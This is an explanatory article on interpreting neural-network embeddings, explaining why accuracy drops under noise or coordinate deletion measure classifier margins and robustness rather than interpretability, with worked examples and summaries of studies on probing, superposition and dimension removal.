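# Interpreting learned embeddings: what perturbation sensitivity shows, and what other methods reveal

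## What an embedding is and what it means to interpret one

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network produces to stand for an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. Search engines, recommendation systems and classifiers then work on the list instead of the input. The list often runs to several hundred numbers, and none of them comes with a label. To interpret an embedding is to find out what those numbers have to do with the thing they stand for. ("Representation" is another word for the same object.)

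One quick way to test an embedding, without special tools, is to add noise to it and see how a classifier's accuracy changes. Suppose a classifier sorts embeddings of film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and gets 90% of them right. After someone adds random noise to every embedding, the same classifier gets only 60% right. The noise may have wiped out information that the embedding held, or the drop may show only that this classifier depended on something fragile. Whether a person could make sense of the numbers seems to be a separate question. Answering these questions requires knowing how the embedding is produced, what the classifier does with it, and what people mean by "interpretability", which has more than one meaning.

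### From input to vector to label

Word vectors are the simplest case. Training adjusts each word's vector until it helps predict the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. Some differences between vectors also correspond to differences in meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) builds partly on the well-known result that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". This arithmetic is not always reliable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

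Embedding a sentence takes an extra step because sentences vary in length but their embeddings must all be the same size. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*. The network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes these vectors through a series of layers that refine them. It then averages the token vectors, or takes the largest value in each position, so the result has the same size for three words as for a paragraph. To compare two texts, a program multiplies their vectors number by number and adds up the products to get the dot product. Dividing this by the product of the two vectors' magnitudes gives the cosine similarity.

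An image network does much the same with pixels. A language model produces vectors, called activations, at every layer as it runs. Most methods for interpreting embeddings also work on activations.

The classifier on top is often very simple. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the embedding, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and b is the constant. A positive score means "favourable" and a negative one "unfavourable". The vectors that score exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two classes, and a change to the embedding alters the label only if it moves the vector across that boundary. Many changes don't affect the score, because the weighted sum depends only on the vector's position along one line, and movement at right angles to that line leaves it the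 same.

### Coordinates and directions

Each number in the vector is a coordinate. A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates, such as the one defined by the classifier's weights. The meaningful quantities in an embedding tend to lie along directions that combine many coordinates. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives a typical example, in which words of praise may all have similar vectors but no single coordinate is likely to represent praise.

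An invented embedding with two coordinates shows how this can happen. The first coordinate is a sentence's sentiment, −2 for a complaint and +2 for praise, and the second is its length, 1 for short and 4 for long. A sentiment classifier needs a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees changes the coordinates to (sentiment − length)/√2 and (sentiment + length)/√2, so the classifier now needs a weight of 1/√2, about 0.71, on each.

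| Sentence | Sentiment | Length | New coordinate 1 | New coordinate 2 | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short praise | +2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 | +2 |
| Long praise | +2 | 4 | −1.41 | 4.24 | +2 |
| Short complaint | −2 | 1 | −2.12 | −0.71 | −2 |
| Long complaint | −2 | 4 | −4.24 | 1.41 | −2 |

The rotation leaves every score unchanged, though both coordinates now mix sentiment with length. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the general result that rotating an embedding, and rotating the weights to match, changes no predictions. Papageorgiou concludes that interpretation should not rest on the values of particular coordinates. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings for any reversible linear transformation, and see no reason why a coordinate in these embeddings should differ from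 any other direction. Coordinates do have a special status in layers where the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Properties are somewhat more likely to line up with coordinates in those layers, though often they still don't.

Rotation is not the only cause of spread-out coding. A network can also pack more properties into a vector than the vector has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy experiments, a small network had to fit five features into two coordinates. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The price is interference, since a readout of one feature also picks up some of the others. (The sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites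 a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, is an attempt to undo the packing.)

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case of superposition. Two features, each present with a small probability p, share one coordinate, whose value is the first minus the second. The value is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is or, with probability p², both are. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately is therefore almost always right when p is small, but the best weighted sum never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. According to the paper, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a real trained network comes from superposition and how much comes from rotation or accidents of training.

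Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that "direction" can mean either a displacement, such as the vector added to "king" to get "queen", or a set of weights by which a vector is multiplied to get a score. Rotating the space changes both in the same way, so the difference is easy to miss. But if one coordinate is stretched tenfold, a displacement along it grows tenfold, while its weight must shrink to a tenth to keep the score the same. The direction that best detects a property is therefore not necessarily the one to move along to change it. For image embeddings, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) adds that a classifier may separate pictures by a concept even though the concept has no consistent direction to move along.

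Some properties have no single direction of either kind. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which spans two dimensions. Lee and colleagues collect several such counterexamples, including this one.

### Encoded, used, readable

People who ask whether an embedding is interpretable may be asking any of three questions. A property is *encoded* if some method can recover it from the vector. It is *used* if removing it changes what a given classifier or network does. A coordinate, direction or description is *readable* if a person can correctly say what it represents or predict from it.

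In the invented embedding, length is encoded, since weights of −0.71 and 0.71 on the rotated coordinates recover it exactly, but the sentiment classifier doesn't use it. Setting length to zero in all four sentences leaves every score in the table unchanged, whereas setting sentiment to zero brings every score to zero, so the classifier can't distinguish praise from complaint. Neither rotated coordinate is readable. Someone who sorted sentences by the first would find short praise at the top, then long praise, then short complaints, then long complaints, and would struggle to name what the coordinate measures. A real embedding has hundreds of such coordinates, each mixing many more than two properties.

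Sentence length is also a good real example, and researchers have looked for it in embeddings since *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016). *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) sorted sentences into six bands by length and trained a small network to predict the band from the embedding alone. Always guessing the most common band gives 20% accuracy. The network reached 66.6% with a plain average of word vectors and 99.4% with embeddings from one encoder trained to reproduce its input. Surprisingly, it reached 73.3% using an untrained encoder with random weights, slightly above the 71.7% for the same design trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. An embedding can evidently encode a property as a by-product of how the network is built.

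Across more than 40 embeddings, Conneau and colleagues also found that those from which length was easier to recover tended to do worse on most practical tasks. This result compares encoders, so it doesn't show whether a particular sentiment classifier uses length. Testing that requires changing the length information in the vector and observing the classifier's output.

Whether a property counts as encoded depends partly on how one tests for it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on the board game Othello. Probes (small classifiers trained to predict a chosen property from the vector) were right only 62% to 75% of the time when trained to separate white pieces from black, but 99% of the time when trained to separate the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The activations encoded the board in terms of which pieces belonged to the current player, rather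 than which were white or black. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes more generally that a probe's failure is poor evidence that information is absent. The shared coordinate in the superposition example supports this, since a weighted sum does badly there even though the information is plainly present.

A probe's success needs checking too, because the probe may have detected a different property that correlates with the one being studied. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, used probes to predict from sentence embeddings how many separate propositions a sentence contains. Longer sentences tend to contain more propositions (the correlation is 0.749), so a probe could do well by detecting only length. Li, Wu and Cui therefore also compared pairs of sentences of exactly equal length. The probes still put 67% to 71% of the pairs in the right order,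 against 50% for chance, so some of the signal was about propositions.

None of this shows whether a model uses the information in an embedding. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the problem to one in neuroscience, where experimenters can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see. For networks, they cite findings that models encode linguistic properties their training task didn't require, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much the model's behaviour depends on the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that some unused information is left over from earlier processing. Which information is used also depends on the system that takes the embedding as input. A topic classifier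 may depend on directions that a sentiment classifier on the same embedding ignores, and the later layers of a language model may depend on others.

A designer can make an embedding readable to people. In a bag-of-words vector, each coordinate counts one word of the vocabulary, so its meaning is known from the start. In the embeddings of *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), each coordinate holds the answer to a yes/no question about the text. So far, readable embeddings have not performed as well as ordinary ones. *LDIR* (2025) notes that bag-of-words vectors perform poorly while strong modern embeddings are hard to interpret, and it proposes a compromise between the two. Opitz and colleagues judge that question-based embeddings do not yet fully match the ordinary kind. A long list of questions is also hard for a reader to take in, even if each question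 is plain.

If a coordinate has no built-in name, a person has to look at the inputs that score highest on it and suggest one. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top-scoring examples for random directions looked coherent about as often as those for trained neurons. People find patterns easily, so a plausible name is not enough, and the definition of "readable" requires a correct one. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes a common check on word embeddings called the word intrusion test. The experimenter takes the five words that score highest on a coordinate, adds one that doesn't belong, and asks someone to pick it out. If people can't, they probably don't see what the five words have in common.

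## What the accuracy drop measures

The noise test in the film-review example has four steps. A researcher runs labelled inputs through the network and keeps the embeddings, then trains a classifier on some of them and records its accuracy on the rest. Next, the researcher perturbs those remaining embeddings and scores the classifier again. The accuracy drop is the clean accuracy minus the perturbed accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 60% is a drop of 30 points. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) uses a ratio instead, accuracy under noise divided by clean accuracy, which comes to 0.67 for the same fall. (The noise in that paper goes on the inputs rather than the embeddings.)

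An accuracy drop is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate guessing would be. With two equally common classes, guessing gets 50%, so a classifier that falls from 90% to 60% has lost three quarters of its advantage over chance. With ten equally common classes, guessing gets 10%, so a classifier at 60% is still far above chance.

### Choosing the perturbation

Random noise adds a different random number to every coordinate, while deletion sets one or more coordinates to a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Even two kinds of noise can give very different accuracy drops. *HOLE* (2025) reports on an image classifier whose accuracy was 96.0% on clean pictures and 91.5% with Gaussian noise, which shifts each value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Accuracy was 62.0% with salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupted only 10% of the pixels. Here too the noise was applied to the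 inputs, but anyone who perturbs an embedding must also choose which kind of noise to use.

The size of the noise is also hard to judge from the number a paper quotes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 4,096 coordinates adds up to a vector about 6.4 long (0.1 × √4096). *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026), which perturbs the input embeddings of language models to detect false answers, uses a default magnitude of 0.1. On Llama-3-8B, this noise was more than 14 times as long as the clean embedding.

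To delete a coordinate, the researcher has to choose a replacement value. Zero is a common choice, but it may be unusual for that coordinate. Suppose one coordinate lies between 9 and 11 for every film review and has a weight of 0.2, so it adds about 2 to every score. The classifier's constant of −2 cancels this, and the other coordinates together contribute +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. Setting the coordinate to zero lowers every score by about 2, so the classifier labels every review unfavourable. If half of the reviews are favourable, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Setting the coordinate to its mean of 10 leaves accuracy at 100%, so the 50-point drop is due entirely to the choice of zero as the replacement.

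Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can delete information that later computation needs, or it can "spoof" that computation by inserting false information, such as a value typical of a different input or one that never occurs alongside the rest of the vector. To separate the two effects, they looked for the constant that does the least damage. Like zero and the mean, this constant contains no information about the particular input, so any extra damage from zero or the mean must come from spoofing.

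They tested this on components inside GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, substituting the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero, 33.0% as much as substituting the mean, and 17.7% as much as substituting the component's value from another, randomly chosen input. These components are parts of a running network rather than finished embeddings, but the result is a good reason not to treat a drop after zeroing as a measure of lost information. Adding noise deletes only part of the information, because the noisy value still depends on the original one.

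### Frozen or retrained

The researcher must also decide whether to freeze the original classifier, keeping the weights it learned from clean embeddings, or retrain it on perturbed embeddings. For example, adding the same large vector to every embedding destroys no information, because subtracting the vector restores the originals. But it can push every embedding to the same side of the frozen classifier's boundary, and accuracy then falls to 50%. A retrained classifier learns a boundary in the new place and recovers all the lost accuracy.

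*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) found a large gap of this kind with images. A network that classified clean photographs with 76.68% accuracy got 0.5% right, without retraining, when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour value. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way got 63.53% right. Only about 13 points of the first network's 76-point drop therefore reflected a loss of usable information, and the rest was a response to unfamiliar pictures.

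This is the problem of distribution shift, in which the test data no longer resemble the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers retraining one of the more defensible remedies, although it requires training a network from scratch for every point on the curve. Retraining takes much less computation with embeddings, because the large network that produces them stays fixed and a researcher retrains only the small classifier on top.

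Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, made the same comparison with vectors inside a network. A linear classifier trained on row vectors from TabICLv2, a model that predicts labels for rows of a table, reached an accuracy of 0.812. When they zeroed the output of one early block of the model, the frozen classifier's accuracy fell to 0.555, but a retrained classifier reached 0.752. Most of the information about the labels was still there, in a form that the original classifier could not use.

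A frozen classifier can depend on coordinates that contain no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 coordinates, only four of which carried a signal. The same random noise affected all 16. A linear model can use the other 12 coordinates to estimate the noise and subtract it from the four with the signal, so it gives those 12 substantial weights. When they deleted the 12 first, the frozen model's accuracy fell quickly because it could no longer subtract the noise properly. When they retrained the model, its accuracy didn't fall until they began to delete the four coordinates with the signal.

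A frozen classifier's accuracy can drop both because it relied on the missing values and because the damaged vectors are unlike those it was trained on. After retraining, accuracy reflects the information that remains. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. More mutual information between the damaged data and the class generally allows higher accuracy after retraining.

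Retraining has its own difficulties. If two coordinates contain the same information, deleting one of them doesn't lower accuracy. The pattern of deletions can also reveal the label. If a researcher chooses which coordinates to delete from each vector by how much they matter for that vector, favourable reviews may tend to have zeros in different places from unfavourable ones, and a new classifier can learn to use the positions of the zeros. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in image tests. Deleting the same coordinates from every vector avoids it.

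### Where the test comes from

The practice of deleting coordinates from an embedding to see how a classifier does without them goes back to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They trained small networks on 50-coordinate word2vec and GloVe word vectors to predict properties of words, such as part of speech, sentiment and frequency. They froze each network, set one coordinate to zero, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. This is a finer measure than accuracy. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.90, its negative logarithm grows about tenfold, but the network still picks the right label, so accuracy doesn't change.

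With GloVe vectors, coordinate 31 mattered far more than the others on almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, coordinate 26 became dominant. Importance spread over most of the other coordinates only after they removed both. The retrained networks still did about as well as before.

| Task | All coordinates | Without 31 | Without 31 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
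| Part of speech (accuracy) | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.914 |
| Named entities (accuracy) | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| Phrase boundaries (accuracy) | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| Word frequency (squared error, lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 |

Frequency is the only task in the table that lost accuracy, and both coordinates correlate with it. Coordinate 31 accounts for 55% of the variation in word frequency and coordinate 26 for 27%. The frozen networks depended on these coordinates, but for the other tasks in the table the rest of the vector held enough information to replace them. Li and colleagues found the coordinates through erasure, but they identified frequency by comparing the coordinates' values with word counts.

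Li and colleagues presented erasure as a way to explain a model's decisions. A reader might infer that the size of the accuracy drop also measures how interpretable the embedding is, but it is hard to find a paper that argues this for noise on embeddings. Li and colleagues did reason similarly about removing words. In another experiment, they erased words from hotel reviews until a classifier changed its rating, and they called one type of network more interpretable than another partly because fewer erasures were enough to change its decision.

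Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, reject this reasoning as a way to compare models. The measure they studied hides the words of a text one by one, starting with the most important, and gives a model a higher score if its label changes sooner. An earlier paper had used such scores to suggest that RoBERTa, a widely used text encoder, might be less interpretable than its predecessor BERT. On a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not, the two models performed about equally well, but RoBERTa scored 11.8 on this measure and BERT scored 30.4. For 86% of the comments, RoBERTa's label never changed, however many words were hidden.

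They point out that about 91% of the comments were inoffensive, and that hiding words in an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score is arguably a good thing. They also found that texts with many hidden words had embeddings unlike those of ordinary texts, which is again distribution shift. They propose calling the measure "sensitivity to iterative masking", which describes the measurement without implying anything about interpretability.

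Two other papers combine noise with interpretability, but neither supports the inference from accuracy. *DINE* (2023) adds noise to the embeddings of a graph's nodes, then calculates interpretability scores for the coordinates rather than a classifier's accuracy. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) defines a "noise score" for embeddings by comparing maps of which parts of the input influence the embedding, one for a real image and one for random pixels.

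### What noise does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, a short calculation gives the expected accuracy under noise exactly. Let y be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let ‖w‖ be the length of the list of weights, √(w₁² + … + w_d²). The margin of an embedding is its signed distance from the boundary:

m = y (w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b) / ‖w‖

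It is positive if the classifier gets the embedding right and negative if the classifier gets it wrong. Adding independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation s to each coordinate changes the score by w₁ε₁ + … + w_dε_d, where ε₁ to ε_d are the noise values. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, and this one has standard deviation s‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ turns the change in score into a distance, so the noise moves the embedding towards or away from the boundary by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s, however many coordinates there are.

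The noisy embedding gets the right label unless the noise carries it across to the wrong side. The probability of a right label is Φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is less than x. For a whole test set:

expected accuracy = average of Φ(m/s) over all the embeddings

An embedding whose margin equals the noise size has an 84% chance of keeping its correct label, since Φ(1) is 0.84. With twice that margin, the chance is 98%, since Φ(2) is 0.98. An embedding that the classifier gets wrong without noise has a negative margin, so adding noise raises its chance of being classified correctly. As the noise grows, the chance of a correct label approaches Φ(0), or 50%, for every embedding.

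Suppose the film-review classifier has the same margin m on all of the 90% of reviews it gets right, and margin −m on all of the 10% it gets wrong. Accuracy under noise is then 0.9 × Φ(m/s) + 0.1 × Φ(−m/s), which equals 60% when s is about 3.1 times m. The drop from 90% to 60% therefore shows that the noise was about three times as large as the typical distance from the boundary. It doesn't show what else the embedding encodes or what any coordinate stands for.

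The calculation also explains how noise can be much longer than the embedding and still barely reduce accuracy. With 768 coordinates and s = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 28, but most of it is parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the label. If the margins are all 2, accuracy is still 98%.

### Rotation, scale and copies

The accuracy curve, which plots expected accuracy against the size of the noise, depends only on the margins. Any change to the embedding that preserves the margins also preserves the curve, even if it makes the embedding unreadable.

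Rotation is such a change. In the earlier example with sentiment and length, every sentence has a margin of 2 before and after the 45-degree rotation. Rotation also leaves Gaussian noise unchanged when its variance is equal in every direction. Both versions therefore get 98% right when s = 1 and 84% when s = 2. Only the original coordinates are readable, but a measure of interpretability based on this curve would give both versions the same score.

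The accuracy curve can also change without any change in the information the embedding encodes. Suppose every margin equals the noise size, so accuracy is 84%. Doubling every number in every embedding, and adjusting the classifier's constant so that its decisions stay the same, doubles all the margins. With the same noise, accuracy rises to 98%. The embedding is now more robust, but it encodes the same information, and its coordinates are as easy to interpret as before.

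Copying the embedding has the same effect. Four copies of a 100-coordinate embedding make 400 coordinates, and each copy gets its own independent noise. A classifier that uses all four equally effectively averages four noisy readings of the same quantity, which halves the noise. In the formula, the total score is four times as large but the length of the weights only doubles, so every margin doubles and accuracy again goes from 84% to 98%. In general, k copies multiply the margins by √k.

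To make comparisons fair, a researcher might set the noise's total length to a fixed fraction of the embedding's length. This corrects for doubling, because the noise doubles too, but not for copying. Four copies double the length of both the embedding and the noise, which leaves the noise on each coordinate unchanged. Adding a coordinate that is 100 for every input would also increase the noise, because it makes the embedding longer, even though that coordinate contains no information.

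Retraining the classifier on noisy embeddings doesn't remove the dependence on scale. The classifier can use only the information that survives the noise, and more survives when the differences between embeddings are large compared with the noise. A retrained curve therefore measures what remains at a given noise level rather than what the embedding originally encoded.

### Deleting one coordinate at a time

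Rotating an embedding can change the result of the deletion test but not the noise test. Suppose an embedding describes objects by colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape (+1 for round, −1 for square). The two features are independent, each value is equally common, and the label to predict is colour. With one feature per coordinate, the classifier needs a weight of 1 on colour and 0 on shape. Deleting colour, by setting it to zero, makes every score zero, so accuracy falls to 50% if the classifier breaks ties at random. Deleting shape leaves accuracy at 100%.

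Shape, like sentence length in the earlier example, is encoded but not used, so a researcher who took the drop as a measure of what the embedding encodes would wrongly conclude that shape was missing. Real systems also contain unused information. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes a translation system in which a classifier could recover a sentence's tense from its vector about 90% of the time, while the system's translations had the right tense only 79% of the time.

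Rotating the space by 45 degrees, as with sentiment and length, makes both coordinates mix colour with shape, and the classifier gives the two coordinates equal weight.

| Object | New coordinate 1 | New coordinate 2 | Score, nothing deleted | Score without coordinate 1 | Score without coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, round | 0 | 1.41 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Red, square | 1.41 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
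| Blue, round | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue, square | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Deleting either coordinate leaves two kinds of object with the correct score and two with a tie. The classifier gets half of the ties right, so accuracy is 75% in both cases. Retraining doesn't help, because the remaining coordinate is zero for both one kind of red object and one kind of blue object, so no classifier can use it to tell them apart. The rotation changed neither the information in the embedding nor the classifier's decisions, but it turned one large drop and one drop of zero into two medium-sized drops.

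Park and colleagues prove a similar point about the retraining test for images. If two pictures differ slightly in many pixels, a researcher has to delete all of those pixels before a retrained classifier confuses the pictures. In rotated coordinates, the whole difference can lie along one axis, so deleting that one coordinate is enough. Park and colleagues suggest moving each picture along a chosen direction instead of deleting pixels, then making the result look like a real picture again.

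One large accuracy drop among many zeros is not evidence that an embedding is readable, because anyone can produce that pattern by rotating the space. For any embedding and any linear classifier, some rotation puts all the classifier's weight on the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate then makes every score the same, which reduces accuracy to 50% if the classes are balanced, while deleting any other coordinate has no effect. This happens whether the first coordinate represents colour or a mixture of fifty properties that nobody could name.

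Duplicated information creates another problem for deletion. If we add a third coordinate that repeats colour to the unrotated embedding, and the classifier uses both copies, deleting either copy alone doesn't lower accuracy. Testing one coordinate at a time would then suggest that none of them matters. *XOmiVAE* found a similar pattern when it used deletion to check which embedding coordinates were important in a model that classifies cancers from molecular data. Removing either of the top two lowered accuracy by 11.9 points on average across 33 tumour types, but removing all of the top coordinates together lowered it to zero. Removing the least important coordinates had no effect, whether one at a time or together.

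This supports their ranking of the coordinates, but the zero needs careful interpretation because they replaced positive values with −1 and negative values with 1, which adds false information instead of just removing information. Doing the same to the colour coordinate would give 0% accuracy instead of 50%, since the classifier would label every red object blue and every blue object red. A retrained classifier would get 100%, because reversed colours are as informative as correct ones.

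Testing coordinates in groups can address duplication, but there are too many groups to test them all. An embedding with 768 coordinates has 294,528 pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly for larger groups. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) note in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that finding the right group by trying every combination is computationally intractable, and that the available shortcuts can miss it.

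### What the drop does establish

The test is a sound measure of how well a particular classifier tolerates a particular kind of damage. Someone who plans to store embeddings at lower precision, for example, needs to know whether rounding errors will make the classifier less accurate. The test can also show which coordinates a frozen classifier uses. If deleting a coordinate by setting it to its mean causes a large drop in accuracy, the classifier was using that coordinate. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the classifier wasn't using it, since another coordinate may have supplied the same information.

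Both results depend on the classifier as well as the embedding. In the unrotated example, a second classifier might use weights of 1 on colour and 0.9 on shape. It still classifies every clean object correctly, because colour always outweighs shape, but red squares and blue round objects now lie very close to the boundary. With noise of size 0.5, the first classifier is right 98% of the time and the second only 78%, even though the embedding is the same. A researcher comparing two embeddings by their accuracy drops would therefore first have to rule out such a difference between the classifiers.

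The formula applies to two classes separated by a flat boundary. With more classes, an embedding has a boundary with each rival class, and noise causes an error if it carries the embedding across any of them. The chance of an error is at most the sum of the chances of crossing each boundary. With ten classes and a margin of twice the noise size at each of the nine boundaries, accuracy is at least 79%, compared with 98% for two classes. If the classifier is a network with a curved boundary, the formula is a good approximation only when the noise is small enough for the nearby boundary to look flat.

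The arguments about rotation, scale and copying also hold for curved decision boundaries. Equal Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so rotating the embedding together with any classifier leaves the expected accuracy unchanged. Doubling every value in the embedding is equivalent to halving the noise, and a classifier that first averages four noisy copies also halves the noise.

The rotation argument fails if some coordinates receive more noise than others. Noise of size 1 on the colour coordinate alone lowers accuracy to 84%, while the same noise on the shape coordinate alone leaves it at 100%. In the rotated version, noise on either coordinate alone gives 92%. Uneven noise can therefore reveal differences between parts of the vector that equal noise on every coordinate cannot, which is why some researchers add noise to one component and then retrain the probe.

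## What happens when parts of real embeddings are removed

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and researchers have repeatedly found that deleting many of them makes little difference. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six text encoders on 14 retrieval tasks, which involve finding the documents that answer a query, and 12 classification tasks. They deleted a random share of the coordinates from every embedding and repeated each test with ten random choices of coordinates.

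For classification, the standard procedure is to retrain the classifier on the shortened embeddings. Retrieval needs no classifier, because a program ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The retrieval score is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. The table gives the percentage of its full score that each encoder kept after half of the coordinates were removed from its embeddings.

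| Encoder | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6 | 97.4 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 97.8 |

Takeshita and colleagues report a loss of under 10%, which is true of every figure here except Contriever's retrieval score. Deleting the last half of the vector instead of a random half gave similar results. E5-Mistral kept 90% of its retrieval score without the last 90% of its 4,096 coordinates.

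### Coordinates that lower the score

To find out why, Takeshita and colleagues deleted one coordinate at a time and scored each encoder again. Many deletions raised the score. In Contriever, deleting any one of 498 of the 768 coordinates improved average retrieval. They call these coordinates "degrading dimensions" and suggest that random deletion lowers scores only slightly because it removes harmful coordinates along with helpful ones. When they deleted only the degrading dimensions, Sentence-T5's retrieval score rose above its original level, and Contriever's fell more slowly than under ordinary truncation. When they deleted only the helpful ones, both scores fell quickly.

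The individual effects are tiny, though. For E5-large, all 1,024 single deletions left the average classification score between about 0.714 and 0.715. Deleting a coordinate that made no real difference would still move the score slightly up or down by chance, so about half of such coordinates would count as degrading. The overlap between tasks also looks close to chance. No coordinate was degrading on all 13 retrieval datasets, and for MPNet a little over 20% were degrading on five of them, while 13 coin tosses give exactly six heads 21% of the time. The result for Sentence-T5 suggests that some of the effects are real, but a firmer test would choose the coordinates using one set of tasks and measure the effect of deleting them on another.

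Even a coordinate that really lowers the score may contain plenty of information. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for topic and one for length, and a search engine ranks documents by dot product. A short query has the vector (1, −1). A long document on exactly the right topic has (1, 1), and a short one that is only half relevant has (0.5, −1). The dot products are 0 and 1.5, so the wrong document ranks first. Without the length coordinate they are 1 and 0.5, and the right document ranks first. The embedding encoded length perfectly and in a readable form, but length was a poor guide to relevance.

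Whether a coordinate is harmful depends on the task. In MPNet, 595 of the 768 coordinates lowered the average retrieval score, but only 246 lowered the average classification score, so at least 349 harmed retrieval without harming classification.

### Redundancy

Another explanation is redundancy, meaning that coordinates carry overlapping information and the remaining ones can make up for those deleted. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on random subsets of the 2,048 coordinates in the image network ResNet50's embedding. With 20% of the coordinates, a classifier for CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with all of them. Different random subsets gave almost the same result.

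They also compared random subsets with principal components. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A random subset with more than about 20% of the coordinates did nearly as well as the same number of leading principal components.

This tolerance depends on the layer having more coordinates than the classifier needs. When Nanda and colleagues used a version of the network with only eight coordinates in that layer, a classifier needed nearly all of them. The tolerance also depends on the task. To keep 90% of the full accuracy, a classifier needed 10% of ResNet50's coordinates for CIFAR10 but 80% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower.

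Takeshita and colleagues rejected redundancy as an explanation for why text embeddings still work when coordinates are removed. They trained two language models, BERT and T5, to produce text embeddings, and saved copies of each at intervals. In T5, correlations between coordinates weakened during training. Weaker correlations should have made each coordinate harder to replace, but half-length embeddings kept about the same share of the full-length score throughout.

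This is weaker evidence against redundancy than it seems. T5's share stayed between about 98% and 102%, so there was hardly any variation for the correlations to explain. An embedding can also be highly redundant even when pairs of its coordinates are only weakly correlated. Suppose each of an embedding's 1,000 coordinates is a different random weighted sum of the same 100 independent numbers. Almost any 100 coordinates are then enough to recover the whole embedding, by solving 100 equations in 100 unknowns. Yet the average absolute correlation between two coordinates is only about 0.08, close to the average of about 0.09 that Takeshita and colleagues measured in T5.

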